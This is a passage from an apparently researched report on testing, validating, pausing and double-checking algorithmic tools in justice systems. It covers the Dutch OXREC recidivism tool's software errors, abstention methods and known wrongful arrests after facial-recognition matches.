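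The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the share of wrong recommendations at about a quarter. The report's figure is 21%, but this is a share of combinations rather than people, so a combination that describes nobody counts as much as one that describes thousands. Three of the four lengths of detention on the form are six months or more, which may be why underestimates made up 75% of the errors for general reoffending. If most people in the real caseload have never been in prison, overestimates could be more common.

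Staff used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. At an error rate of 21%, about 9,000 people a year would have received the wrong category, but the true number could be well above or below that. The Inspectorate did not trace how the scores affected individual advice or sentences.

### Checks before launch

A reference case is an invented person whose correct score someone has worked out by hand from the published formula. Programmers enter the case before launch and after every change to the software, and the software's score must match the one worked out by hand. The Inspectorate found that the probation services had too few software tests to detect the errors.

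Running the program on two reference cases would have exposed the swap. Suppose two men give identical answers, except that one has just served a year in prison and the other has done community service. If the published formulas give them risks of 45% and 33% (invented figures), the program would have returned 33% for the first man and 45% for the second.

A tester without worked answers might still have found that order odd. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of Dutch ex-prisoners are in trouble with the law again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or probation supervision. Some of that gap exists because prisoners more often had a criminal record already. It therefore doesn't prove that a man who went to prison should score higher than an otherwise identical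 man who didn't, but it is reason enough to look up the formula.

The choice of cases matters. A man who had served four months and had no drug problem would have passed the test, because for him the first two errors cancelled out. The wrong drug weight is even harder to spot by eye. OXREC is a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting whether and when something will happen. In its basic form, the risk is

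risk = 1 − S^exp(L)

where L is the sum of the person's weights and S is the share of people with L = 0 who would not reoffend in the period. A weight that is 0.059 too low turns a true risk of 40% into about 38%. Nobody reading a report would notice, but a comparison with a hand-calculated answer would fail at once. A good set therefore has at least one case for every formula and every weight, and cases on both sides of each boundary, such as five and seven months in detention. For thirteen questions that means a few dozen cases.

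Reference cases show that the program follows the formula, but not that the formula suits the people the agency will use it on. To check that, the agency has to validate the formula on the local population by scoring people whose later behaviour it already knows and comparing the scores with that behaviour. OXREC's developer did this before the launch with data on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in the original Swedish study, and the predicted risks were far too high, so the developer scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor. This validation could not have caught the swap, because the error was in software that the probation services built themselves.

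The Inspectorate also objected that OXREC's weights still come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. In an email to NL Times (2026), Seena Fazel, one of the developers, rejected the claim that the tool "relies" on old Swedish data. He said his team had revised and adapted it for the Dutch population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. He attributed the flawed predictions to errors in the local software, which the original developers had no part in.

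Fazel's argument about the software is good, and the Inspectorate says it did not judge the scientific quality of the model. His answer on the data is less convincing. Scaling all the predictions down corrects their average level but does not change the Swedish weights. Suppose half of a group has a 20% risk and the other half 40%, and the model gives everyone 45%. Multiplying by two thirds gives everyone 30%, which is the correct average but is 10 points too high for the first half and 10 points too low for the second.

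The Dutch version also changed the definitions of eleven of the thirteen facts. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch form also counts volunteering and looking after one's children. The Inspectorate pointed out that the probation services could have recalculated the weights with the data they had collected since 2018.

Software that works correctly still needs validation. The same services use three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the inspectors found no errors in those programs. But the only Dutch validation of one tool used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not check calibration. The inspectors found no Dutch validation of the other two.

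EU law may make such testing compulsory. The Inspectorate considers OXREC a high-risk system under the AI Act, which would impose requirements on accuracy and human oversight from August 2030. The probation services had replied that OXREC is not AI because it doesn't keep learning. Whether it counts as AI remains an open question, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OXREC as its example to work out where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

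### Checks on each case

Once in use, the system should check the input before it calculates anything. A face search can measure how many pixels lie between the eyes, how blurred the picture is and how far the head is turned, and return nothing if the picture is outside the limits the agency has tested. Because an officer may be tempted to get around a refusal by sharpening the image or filling in a hidden part of the face, the system should accept only the original file and log every attempt.

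Software can also catch contradictions on a form, such as a first conviction dated before the person's birth, or a full-time job in Rotterdam during a prison term in Groningen. Missing answers are more dangerous because a program can hide them. The original OXREC included severe mental illness, which raises the predicted risk. The Dutch validation data had no information on this, so the Dutch version treats everyone as if they were not severely ill, and a probation officer who knows that a man has psychosis cannot enter it. The Dutch version also leaves out migration background to avoid direct ethnic discrimination, but it does this by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for immigrants, because immigrants made up that share of the Swedish prisoners.

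The system can handle an unknown fact better by calculating the score for each possible answer. If a man's risk is 36% without severe mental illness and 43% with it, he is in the medium category either way, so the missing fact does little harm. If the figures are 46% and 54%, his category depends on the missing fact, and the system should request it or give no category.

A complete form may still describe someone unlike anybody in the data behind the model. The simplest safeguard is a written list of people the tool is not for. OXREC's weights come only from data on convicted prisoners, so a strict list would have barred its use on suspects until someone had shown that it worked for them. For less obvious cases, the software can count how many people in the original data closely resemble the new person and withhold a score if there are fewer than, for example, fifty. Face recognition software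 can apply a similar check by measuring how much a picture differs from those its developers used.

These checks cover only the inputs, so they will not detect a change in how those inputs relate to reoffending. An unemployed man of 30 would enter the same facts on the form in Utrecht in 2026 as in Stockholm in 2005, even if unemployment is now a much weaker predictor of whether he will reoffend.

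### When the system should give no answer

When a case passes all these checks but is still too uncertain for a recommendation, the system can abstain, which means passing the case to a person without a recommendation. In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule that a machine should abstain whenever the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from abstaining.

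This example uses the ten-to-one ratio from the previous section, with a penalty of 10 for a wrong hold and 1 for a wrong release, and adds a penalty of 0.5 for a referral without a recommendation. If p is again the risk of harm if the person is released, the expected penalty is p for recommending release and 10 × (1 − p) for recommending a hold.

| p | Cost of recommending release | Cost of recommending a hold | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
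|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 7.00 | 0.50 | Recommend release |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Recommend a hold |

Release has a lower expected loss than referral when p is below 0.5. A hold has a lower expected loss than referral when 10 × (1 − p) is below 0.5, so when p is above 0.95. The system should refer everyone in between. Pretrial tools will rarely put anyone above 0.95, so with these losses such a tool would in practice either recommend release or recommend nothing. ICE's detention tool had roughly the opposite limit after it lost its option to recommend release.

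The result depends heavily on the cost of referral, which has to cover the reviewer's mistakes as well as her time. If overwork raises that cost to 0.8, the system refers only people whose p is between 0.8 and 0.92, and if the cost rises above about 0.91, it refers no one. If an agency let its backlog set this cost, the system would make more recommendations when people had less time to check them. It would be safer to fix the range in advance and add reviewers when referrals pile up. The rule also assumes that p is calibrated. With errors as large as OXREC's, people near a boundary would end up on the wrong side of it.

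A reviewer can also draw conclusions from a missing recommendation. If she knows the thresholds, she can work out that a man without a recommendation probably has a risk above 50%, and she may treat him as dangerous for that reason. The system should at least state why it gave no answer, because a blurred photograph or a missing file is not evidence against the person. The problem has no complete solution when the system gave no answer because the case was close.

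Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, although people are better at some cases than others. In learning to defer, developers train the system to estimate whether the model or the human is more likely to be right in each case. Suppose the model is right in 80% of theft cases and 60% of domestic violence cases, while the human is right in 70% of theft cases and 75% of domestic violence cases. With equal numbers of each, the model alone is right 70% of the time and the human alone 72.5%. If the model handles the thefts and the human handles the domestic violence cases, together they are right 77.5% of the time.

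*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed this method and tested it on COMPAS data with simulated human decision-makers. Learning from real ones is harder because developers need many past cases with both the human's decision and the true outcome, and there is no outcome for people who stayed in jail. Staff also leave, tire and change their habits, so a system trained on last year's reviewers may send the wrong cases to this year's.

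Conformal prediction is another way to decide when to abstain. The system gives every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate, which may be more than one. To get 90% coverage, developers take, say, 999 past cases that the model has not seen. They record the probability the model gave to the actual outcome in each case, then set a cut-off that 900 of those probabilities met. Suppose the cut-off is 30%. A new person with a 20% predicted risk gets the single answer "will not reoffend", because only that outcome has a probability of at least 30%. A person with a 40% predicted risk gets both answers, because their probabilities are 40% and 60%, and the system refers him.

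If new cases come from the same population as the 999, the answer given will include the truth at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model gives both answers more often. But the guarantee applies to all cases taken together, not to each group within them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to a common group for which the system is right 95% of the time, and 100 belong to a rare group for which it is right 45% of the time. The system is then right for 855 + 45 = 900 people, which meets the guarantee even though it is wrong for most of the rare group.

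The definite answers can also be less accurate than the overall rate. If 600 people out of 1,000 get both answers, all 600 count as correct, because one of the two must come true. The system could then be wrong about 100 of the other 400, a quarter of those who got a single answer, and total coverage would still be 90%. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group if they have enough data, but they can't do the same for each person. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for each person without further assumptions about the data.

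### Language models that check their own answers

An agency may also want a language model to read a long case file, for instance to find the date a detention order expires. Research from 2025 gives reasons not to rely on asking the model how sure it is or having it check its own answer, although either safeguard would be easy to add.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always improves a model's expected score. They propose a remedy much like Chow's rule, in which the instructions state a confidence level and wrong answers lose enough points that guessing below that level lowers the expected score. At a level of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

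*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no known answer, lacked necessary details or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Newer models may do better, but an agency would have to test this on its own files.

The evidence on self-correction is more mixed. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same errors in a model's own answer and in a user's message. Models often corrected the user's error but left their own alone. Adding the word "Wait" after the answer removed most of the difference, so the models could often find the error when prompted to check. A second pass may therefore be worth running, but it isn't an independent check, because the same model reads the same file and is likely to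 misread an ambiguous date the same way again.

Suppose a model misreads 5% of files and a second pass checks its answers. If the second pass missed only 5% of the errors, whatever their cause, one file in 400 would still have an undetected error. If it repeated the first mistake 60% of the time, 3% of files would. Using a different model for the second pass helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. To check an expiry date, it is better to have a clerk open the original order, or to have ordinary software compare the model's answer with the court's register.

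### When to switch the tool off

A tool that passes every test at launch can still become inaccurate as people, laws and police practice change. The agency should keep comparing predictions with outcomes and decide in advance how large a gap will require shutting the tool off.

Suppose 200 people have a score of 30%. If the tool is calibrated, about 60 of them should reoffend. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

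√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5

If 82 people reoffend, that is 22 more than expected, or 3.4 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a result that high less than once in a thousand times. A rule that pauses the tool at three standard deviations would take effect if 80 or more people reoffended, or 40 or fewer.

A stricter rule would catch problems sooner but also stop sound tools more often. An agency that checks ten score bands every month makes 120 checks a year. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it can expect about one false alarm every three years, and with a threshold of two, five or six a year. Staff who get a false alarm every other month will probably start to ignore the alarms.

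Moderate errors are hard to detect in small groups. If the true risk of those 200 people were 35%, the three-deviation rule would detect the error only about 8% of the time. With 2,000 people, it would do so about 96% of the time. OXREC's average errors for general reoffending were around five or six points. The probation services had tens of thousands of cases a year, which was more than enough data to detect errors of that size.

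But they would have had to look at prisoners and non-prisoners separately. Suppose, of the people scored at 35%, the prisoners had a 41% risk of reoffending and the others 29%. In a group with equal numbers of each, 35% would reoffend and the tool would look perfectly calibrated.

The calculation also assumes that people's outcomes are independent of one another. A police crackdown can raise recorded reoffending for everyone at once, and the tool would then appear to fail even though nobody's behaviour had changed. That is still a good reason to pause the tool and find out why. Some other failures can be detected without statistics, and the agency can list them beforehand.

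| What happens | What the agency does | What it needs before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A reference case gives the wrong result | Stops the tool at once | A repair, and a pass on the full set of cases |
| The software or a definition on the form changes | Keeps the new version out of use | A pass on the full set, and new validation if the meaning of a fact has changed |
| The share of missing answers, high scores or refusals jumps | Pauses the affected group | An explanation, and a correction if one is needed |
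| Outcomes in any group are three standard deviations from the prediction | Pauses the tool for that group | New calibration, tested on people not used to calculate it |

The first three conditions are particularly useful because outcomes arrive late. Nobody can check a two-year prediction until two years have passed, and national statistics take longer still. The most recent national reoffending figures cover 2012 to 2022, according to a Dutch government letter of September 2026 reproduced in 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026). But OXREC also gives a one-year risk, so the probation services could have started checking predictions in 2019. Individual officers were unlikely to notice the problem, because they often never learn whether the people they advised on reoffended. And outcomes can reveal errors only about people who were free to reoffend, so a tool that wrongly keeps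 people in jail may never trigger the last condition in the table.

The Dutch case also shows how hard it is to stop a tool without a plan. The Inspectorate warned the boards of the three organisations about OXREC in July 2025. The organisations began work on the software and the missing privacy assessments, but the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register still listed the tool as "In use" in mid-December. According to the report, suspending OXREC would be logical if the services could not repair it quickly, but the services said that this would seriously disrupt their work.

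The services paused OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, explains that a responsible pause took time to prepare because it changed the daily work of many staff. At the usual rate, staff would have used OXREC about 25,000 more times between the warning and the pause. Some of those scores may have been better than earlier ones, because the services had started repairs, which the Inspectorate did not examine.

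While OXREC is off, probation staff still assess the risk of reoffending. They use their existing structured method, which covers nine areas, including housing, money, addiction and attitude, and a second reader or a colleague's review replaces the score. That seems a sensible fallback, and the services could have written it down before the launch in 2018. Their training is unlikely to have made the change easier, because a training podcast had told staff that their judgment without OXREC was as reliable as tossing a coin.

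The pause also has drawbacks. The ministry argues that a properly run OXREC makes advice more efficient and consistent, and it wants to resume using the tool once the services have made all the improvements. Programmers could presumably correct the swap in a day, but fixing the weights, the changed definitions and the missing facts will take much longer. The services are also investigating whether using two of the thirteen facts, neighbourhood and income, indirectly discriminates against people with a migration background. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

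In February 2026 an MP asked whether anyone had demonstrably received too heavy a sentence because of an algorithm's estimate. The state secretary answered no in March, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026). This is weak reassurance, since the Inspectorate had not checked how the scores affected individual cases. A pause protects only people staff have not yet assessed. For people already assessed, an agency that has kept the original answers can run them through the corrected program, identify everyone whose category changes, and start with those still locked up.

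## Checking a match against independent evidence before an arrest

A face search that passes every quality check can still return an innocent person who looks like the culprit, so an investigator has to decide what else to find out before asking for a warrant. American police have arrested people who were wrongly matched when a phone call or a bank statement would probably have cleared them. In other cases the investigator did look for confirmation, but relied on a photo line-up that could add little evidence beyond the match itself.

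### What makes evidence independent

Evidence is independent of a face match if the candidate's resemblance to the culprit has no effect on what the evidence shows. For example, a detective investigating a burglary may request a man's bank record only because the software named him, but the record is still independent evidence because his resemblance to the burglar doesn't affect where he buys petrol.

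Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change the odds that a candidate is guilty:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the candidate is guilty, divided by the probability of seeing it if he is innocent. In the invented burglary search, about 4% of matches were right, so the odds that any one candidate was guilty were 0.045 to 1. The travel record had a likelihood ratio of 100, which raised those odds to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 82%.

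Suppose the detective uses a photo line-up instead. American police often show a witness six photographs, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. Say a witness picks the burglar 80% of the time when his picture is there. If an innocent man came under suspicion for a reason unrelated to his face, such as owning a similar van, she might pick him 8% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. But if software chose him from 10 million people because he looks like the burglar, she might pick him 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2. The odds that the suspect is the burglar then rise only from 0.045 to 0.09, a probability of about 8%.

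Lawyers for Robert Dillon, the Florida man whom software rated a 93% match, argue in ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the fillers add to the problem. Police choose fillers who resemble the suspect. If the suspect is an innocent look-alike, he will usually resemble the culprit more than the fillers do, because they were chosen to look like him. This is a plaintiff's argument, but it follows from how a face search works. The lawyers add that in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests, a witness picked the falsely matched person from a photo array. That figure doesn't show how often such line-ups go wrong, because nobody has counted the times a witness rejected the look-alike and the police moved on.

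The ratio of 2 is only an illustration. A witness who stood beside the burglar for ten minutes may have noticed things that a ceiling camera missed, and her choice would then be stronger evidence. The larger danger is that an officer will combine the two results incorrectly. If he reads a score of 93 as a 93% chance of guilt and applies the line-up's ordinary ratio of 10, he gets odds of 133 to 1, or more than 99%, when the correct figure in the example is 8%.

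Physical comparison is better at ruling out a candidate than at confirming a match. If a candidate has the burglar's hair and jaw, this adds almost no evidence against him, because the search selected him for features like these. But a tattoo that the burglar lacks can rule him out, however alike their faces are.

Independent records can mislead too if the detective checks enough of them. Suppose she checks 20 facts about a candidate, and each has a 1% chance of linking an innocent person to the crime by coincidence. The chance of at least one coincidence is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A single link found this way has a likelihood ratio of 5 or 6 at most, compared with up to 100 if she had checked only that fact. She should decide beforehand what to look for, and record the checks that found nothing.

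### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to take money from other people's accounts at banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

A West Fargo investigator had used Clearview AI, a commercial service that compares faces with pictures collected from the internet, to search for the face on a fake identity card. According to Lipps's complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the search returned a picture of her from social media. A forger can put anyone's picture on a card, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured, who was not necessarily the person at the bank counter.

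Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted this mistake in March 2026. He said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps's defence lawyer, Jay Greenwood, says the police searched stills from the security cameras, but the chief and the complaint both say the image searched was the fake card.

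The next steps taken by the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, are partly in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* relays local reporting that a detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and concluded from her face, body type and hair that she was the thief. If so, his check relied on resemblance, as the original match had. Lipps alleges that he did not examine her financial or travel records or show her photograph to the bank tellers. WRGA's *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026) adds her claim that the woman on the surveillance video had a different build and no neck tattoo, whereas Lipps has one.

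West Fargo's police had the same match and did not act on it. The department told MPR News that it sent prosecutors no charges against Lipps and lacked the evidence to charge anyone for the theft in West Fargo. The complaint alleges that the department did not act on the match because nothing corroborated it. The two departments were investigating different thefts and may have had different evidence, but the contrast in their responses makes it hard to blame the software alone for the warrant.

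US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony counts and could not pay a $100,000 bond. Greenwood obtained her bank records, which showed her depositing Social Security cheques and buying petrol and cigarettes near home at the time of the thefts. Police interviewed her for the first time on 19 December, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after the charges were dismissed. She had been in custody for 163 days, and says she lost her home, her car and her dog.

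The match may not account for all of that time. Travis Stefonowicz, Zibolski's successor, said in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* that Tennessee had held Lipps on a probation violation. He could not determine whether that or her fight against extradition had kept her there so long. He also said that the dismissal allows prosecutors to refile the charges, and that his department was still investigating who took part in the fraud.

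Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that Heck presented the match as a positive identification and concealed evidence in her favour. The defendants deny this, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They say investigators used the match alongside other methods, and they claim several kinds of immunity. They concede that Fargo's police had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the defendants want the case dismissed with prejudice, which would stop Lipps from bringing it again.

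The claim about other methods could matter a good deal at trial. Heck had some corroboration if those methods produced a fact that tied Lipps to Fargo, even if it later proved wrong, but not if they were only her licence and her social media pictures.

### Checks that other police forces missed

In the Dillon case, the police ran a line-up and also had evidence against the match. This account comes from Dillon's complaint, which no court has yet tested. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant at another agency reported a 93% match to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

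The lead investigator telephoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been on duty that night but busy. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had also told police that the culprit was a regular customer. Familiarity normally makes an identification more trustworthy, so her mistake suggests how convincing a look-alike can be.

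The investigator should have doubted that a regular customer would live 300 miles away. He did ask for number-plate data, and cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county over three days. This is evidence against guilt but doesn't rule it out, since Dillon could have come in someone else's car. If the chance of cameras recording neither vehicle was 30% assuming Dillon was guilty and 100% assuming he was innocent, the likelihood ratio is 0.3, which would lower the 8% probability in the earlier example to under 3%.

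According to the complaint, the investigator left the plate search, the distance, the words "regular customer", the phone call and the poor quality of the picture out of his warrant application. The application did say that the manager had picked the same man as the software, as if these were separate findings. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

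A different error led to the arrest of a supermarket manager in Jacksonville, whom WLRN's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) calls Nick. An officer posing online as a 13-year-old girl had received photographs from a man who wanted to meet her. Face recognition correctly identified Nick in the photographs, but someone else had taken them from the internet to impersonate him. Nick spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children for a time, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. Better face recognition would not have helped him, because the police needed to find out who controlled the account.

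Police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, roughly 100 miles away. Software had matched the burglar to an old custody photograph of Choudhury, who looked different from the man in the footage. An old photograph weakens both the search and any check that reuses it, because each compares the burglar with the candidate as he looked years ago. Officers at the door can make a better check before an arrest by comparing the footage with the man in front of them.

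Robert Williams was the first American publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A security contractor had picked him out of a photo line-up, but she had not seen the theft. She had only watched the video, so she was repeating the search by eye from the same footage.

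### Detroit's rules

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to a settlement that limits what its police may do with a match. The rules follow the order of an investigation:

1. A match gives detectives a lead, and they may not arrest anyone on the match alone.
2. Before they put the candidate in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links him to the crime.
3. They may not arrest on a match followed directly by a line-up, even if the witness is certain.
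4. The department trains officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
5. It audits its cases back to 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second rule is unusual. It matters in practice whether the line-up comes first, because police may stop looking for other evidence once a witness confidently picks someone. The order makes no difference in Bayes' rule, where a travel record that multiplies the odds by 100 and a line-up that multiplies them by 2 bring the burglary candidate to 90% either way. A witness may also come to remember the face she picked instead of the one she saw, which makes her evidence unreliable if the police later find the right man. Under Detroit's rule, police never show a witness an innocent candidate who has no other link to the crime.

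Officers can get around a looser rule. In a written order, Jacksonville Beach had already called results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination". The order did not explain what that determination required, so an officer could easily suppose that a line-up was enough. Detroit's third rule excludes that interpretation. According to Dillon's complaint, Indiana now has a similar prohibition.

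Early evidence from Detroit is encouraging but limited. The city accounts for three of the wrongful arrests in the complaint, those of Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023, and all three came before the settlement. But some cases take years to become public, so a wrongful arrest in Detroit last year could still be unknown. Police acting for a Maryland force arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, for example, and the press did not report it until April 2026.

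### Departments that ignored their own standards

Failures like the Jacksonville Beach order have happened elsewhere. The Washington Post reviewed records from 23 police departments and reported in January 2025 that 15 had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. The Post looked at departments with detailed records available, so the share may be different elsewhere, and some of those arrested were presumably guilty. But the findings suggest that a department's written policy is a poor guide to what its detectives do.

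The Post also documented at least eight wrongful arrests. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the findings, investigators in every case had skipped a basic step that would have cleared the person, such as checking an alibi or comparing physical descriptions. Ignorance of the technology's limits does not seem to be the main explanation, because police in at least five of seven wrongful arrest cases had received explicit warnings that a match does not amount to probable cause, according to a 2024 ACLU submission cited in the same article.

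Fargo wrote its first facial recognition policy after the Lipps case. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) treats a match only as a lead and forbids arrests based solely on it. Officers should submit all available pictures from an incident, which would have helped with the mix-up over the fake card. They may no longer use other police departments' software. Most usefully, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor, so someone other than the detective reviews the evidence and can send the case back.

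The policy still has gaps. Its examples of additional evidence include interviews, phone data and bank records, which are good choices. They also include a review of social media accounts, which might show where a candidate was on the day but might only repeat the comparison of faces. The policy also has no rule about line-ups and does not list what a warrant application must include.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

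The latest count, by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, is at least 16 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States (reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, September 2026). The Post had counted eight in January 2025, and Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in July 2026. Several of the newly counted arrests date from earlier years, so the increase does not mean that police wrongly arrested eight more people in those 20 months.

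Counts also differ because people disagree about what belongs in them. Nick's arrest involved a correct match to the wrong man, so it would count as a police error but not a software error. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, maintained that the software had matched him wrongly but never received the records he needed to challenge the match. A list may also miss someone. Kylese Perryman, who is suing over his arrest with the help of the ACLU of Minnesota, is not among the examples in Dillon's complaint.

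The true number is probably higher than any of these. Suspects often don't know that software identified them, and Nate Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, says some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail would not appear on the lists either.

The count of sixteen wrongful arrests can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests nationwide have followed a face match. Sixteen would be 1.6% of 1,000 such arrests but 0.016% of 100,000. Even a low rate would not excuse Lipps's 163 days in custody. The investigators in these cases had other ways to discover the error, so a high rate would not by itself show that the software was bad.

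### Why police want the leads

Police value face recognition mainly for crimes in which they have a picture and no name. The burglary example supports this use more than its 4% figure suggests. Before the search, each of the 10 million people in the gallery had a one in 20 million chance of being the burglar. A match multiplies a person's odds of being the burglar by 900,000. In 45% of searches the burglar is on a list of ten or eleven names, and no witness description narrows a city down to so few people.

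Stefonowicz describes face recognition as a way to generate leads through state and national intelligence centres. Fargo's policy also allows searches to identify trafficking victims and the dead. It allows searches to identify suspects only in felony and serious misdemeanour cases, and only after other means of identification have failed. A West Fargo captain, quoted in Lipps's complaint, called the technology "close to a last-ditch effort".

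In the burglary example, the figure of 78% correct matches at the stricter threshold rests on assumptions about the error rate and the gallery that investigators can rarely check. If a force knew that figure for its own searches, it would have a strong argument that a match gives probable cause without corroboration. Independent evidence protects the candidate if the assumptions are wrong. When the match is right, the check is a small burden on the police, because evidence with a ratio of 100 makes a 78% match almost certain.

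Requiring corroboration will sometimes leave a correct match unused, because the culprit left no other trace. Checking leads also intrudes on innocent people, since a detective searching for one burglar may have to look into the lives of ten people who did nothing. That is a reason to begin with checks that use what the police already hold, and to ask for bank or phone records only about the candidates who remain.

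### A checklist in order of cost

The order of the checks also affects how long they take. Suppose a quick check takes one hour and clears half of all innocent candidates, while a records search takes four hours and clears 90%. Starting with the quick check takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours per innocent candidate. Starting with the records search takes an average of 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1 hours, which adds 11 hours for every ten innocent candidates.

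The cases suggest six checks, the cheapest investigative ones first:

| Check | Question for the investigator | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Whereabouts | Does the candidate live near the scene, and was he there? | Dillon, 300 miles away |
| Physical differences | Does he have a scar, tattoo, build or age that doesn't fit the culprit? | Choudhury; Lipps, according to her complaint |
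| Identity papers and accounts | Does the picture show the culprit, or someone whose face the culprit borrowed? | Lipps; Nick |
| Records | Do bank, phone, travel or laboratory records include or exclude him? | Lipps |
| Identification | Did the witness see the culprit, and does other evidence already link the candidate to the crime? | Williams |
| Disclosure | Does the judge know how the police found him and what points the other way? | Dillon, according to his complaint |

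Police reasonably worry that the first check, a phone call to the suspect, will warn a guilty man to run or destroy evidence. They can often start without calling. An address and a number-plate search were enough to raise serious doubt about Dillon. When a bank fraud suspect is 1,200 miles away, a detective can also ask the local police whether anyone has seen her lately.

Police can check a match against physical evidence the culprit left behind. Wessler told A&E that police in the Lipps case had the thief's fingerprints and DNA. If that is right, a laboratory could have compared them with Lipps's before anyone put her on a plane. Fingerprints and DNA are useful here because the software cannot have used them to select the candidate.

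The identifying witness should be someone who saw the culprit in person, not on the footage used in the search. The officer who runs the line-up should not know which photograph is the suspect's, and should tell the witness that the culprit may not be there. Police could also choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the candidate does, perhaps other people the software returned whose alibis have been confirmed. If a witness wrongly picks someone half the time, and spreads her choices evenly over six such faces, she will pick an innocent candidate about 8% of the time instead of 40%. Real witnesses may not follow this pattern, so a force should test the method before relying on it.

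Full disclosure in a warrant application takes little effort, but it can lead the judge to refuse the warrant, which is presumably why investigators are tempted to leave things out. The application should state that software supplied the name, how many other candidates it returned, where the picture came from and how good it was. It should also list every check that failed. In Dillon's case, the judge read of a 93% match and a witness who had picked the same man. By Dillon's account, the application left out that the witness knew the culprit as a regular and that Dillon lived at the other end of the state.

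## Designing the reviewer's task

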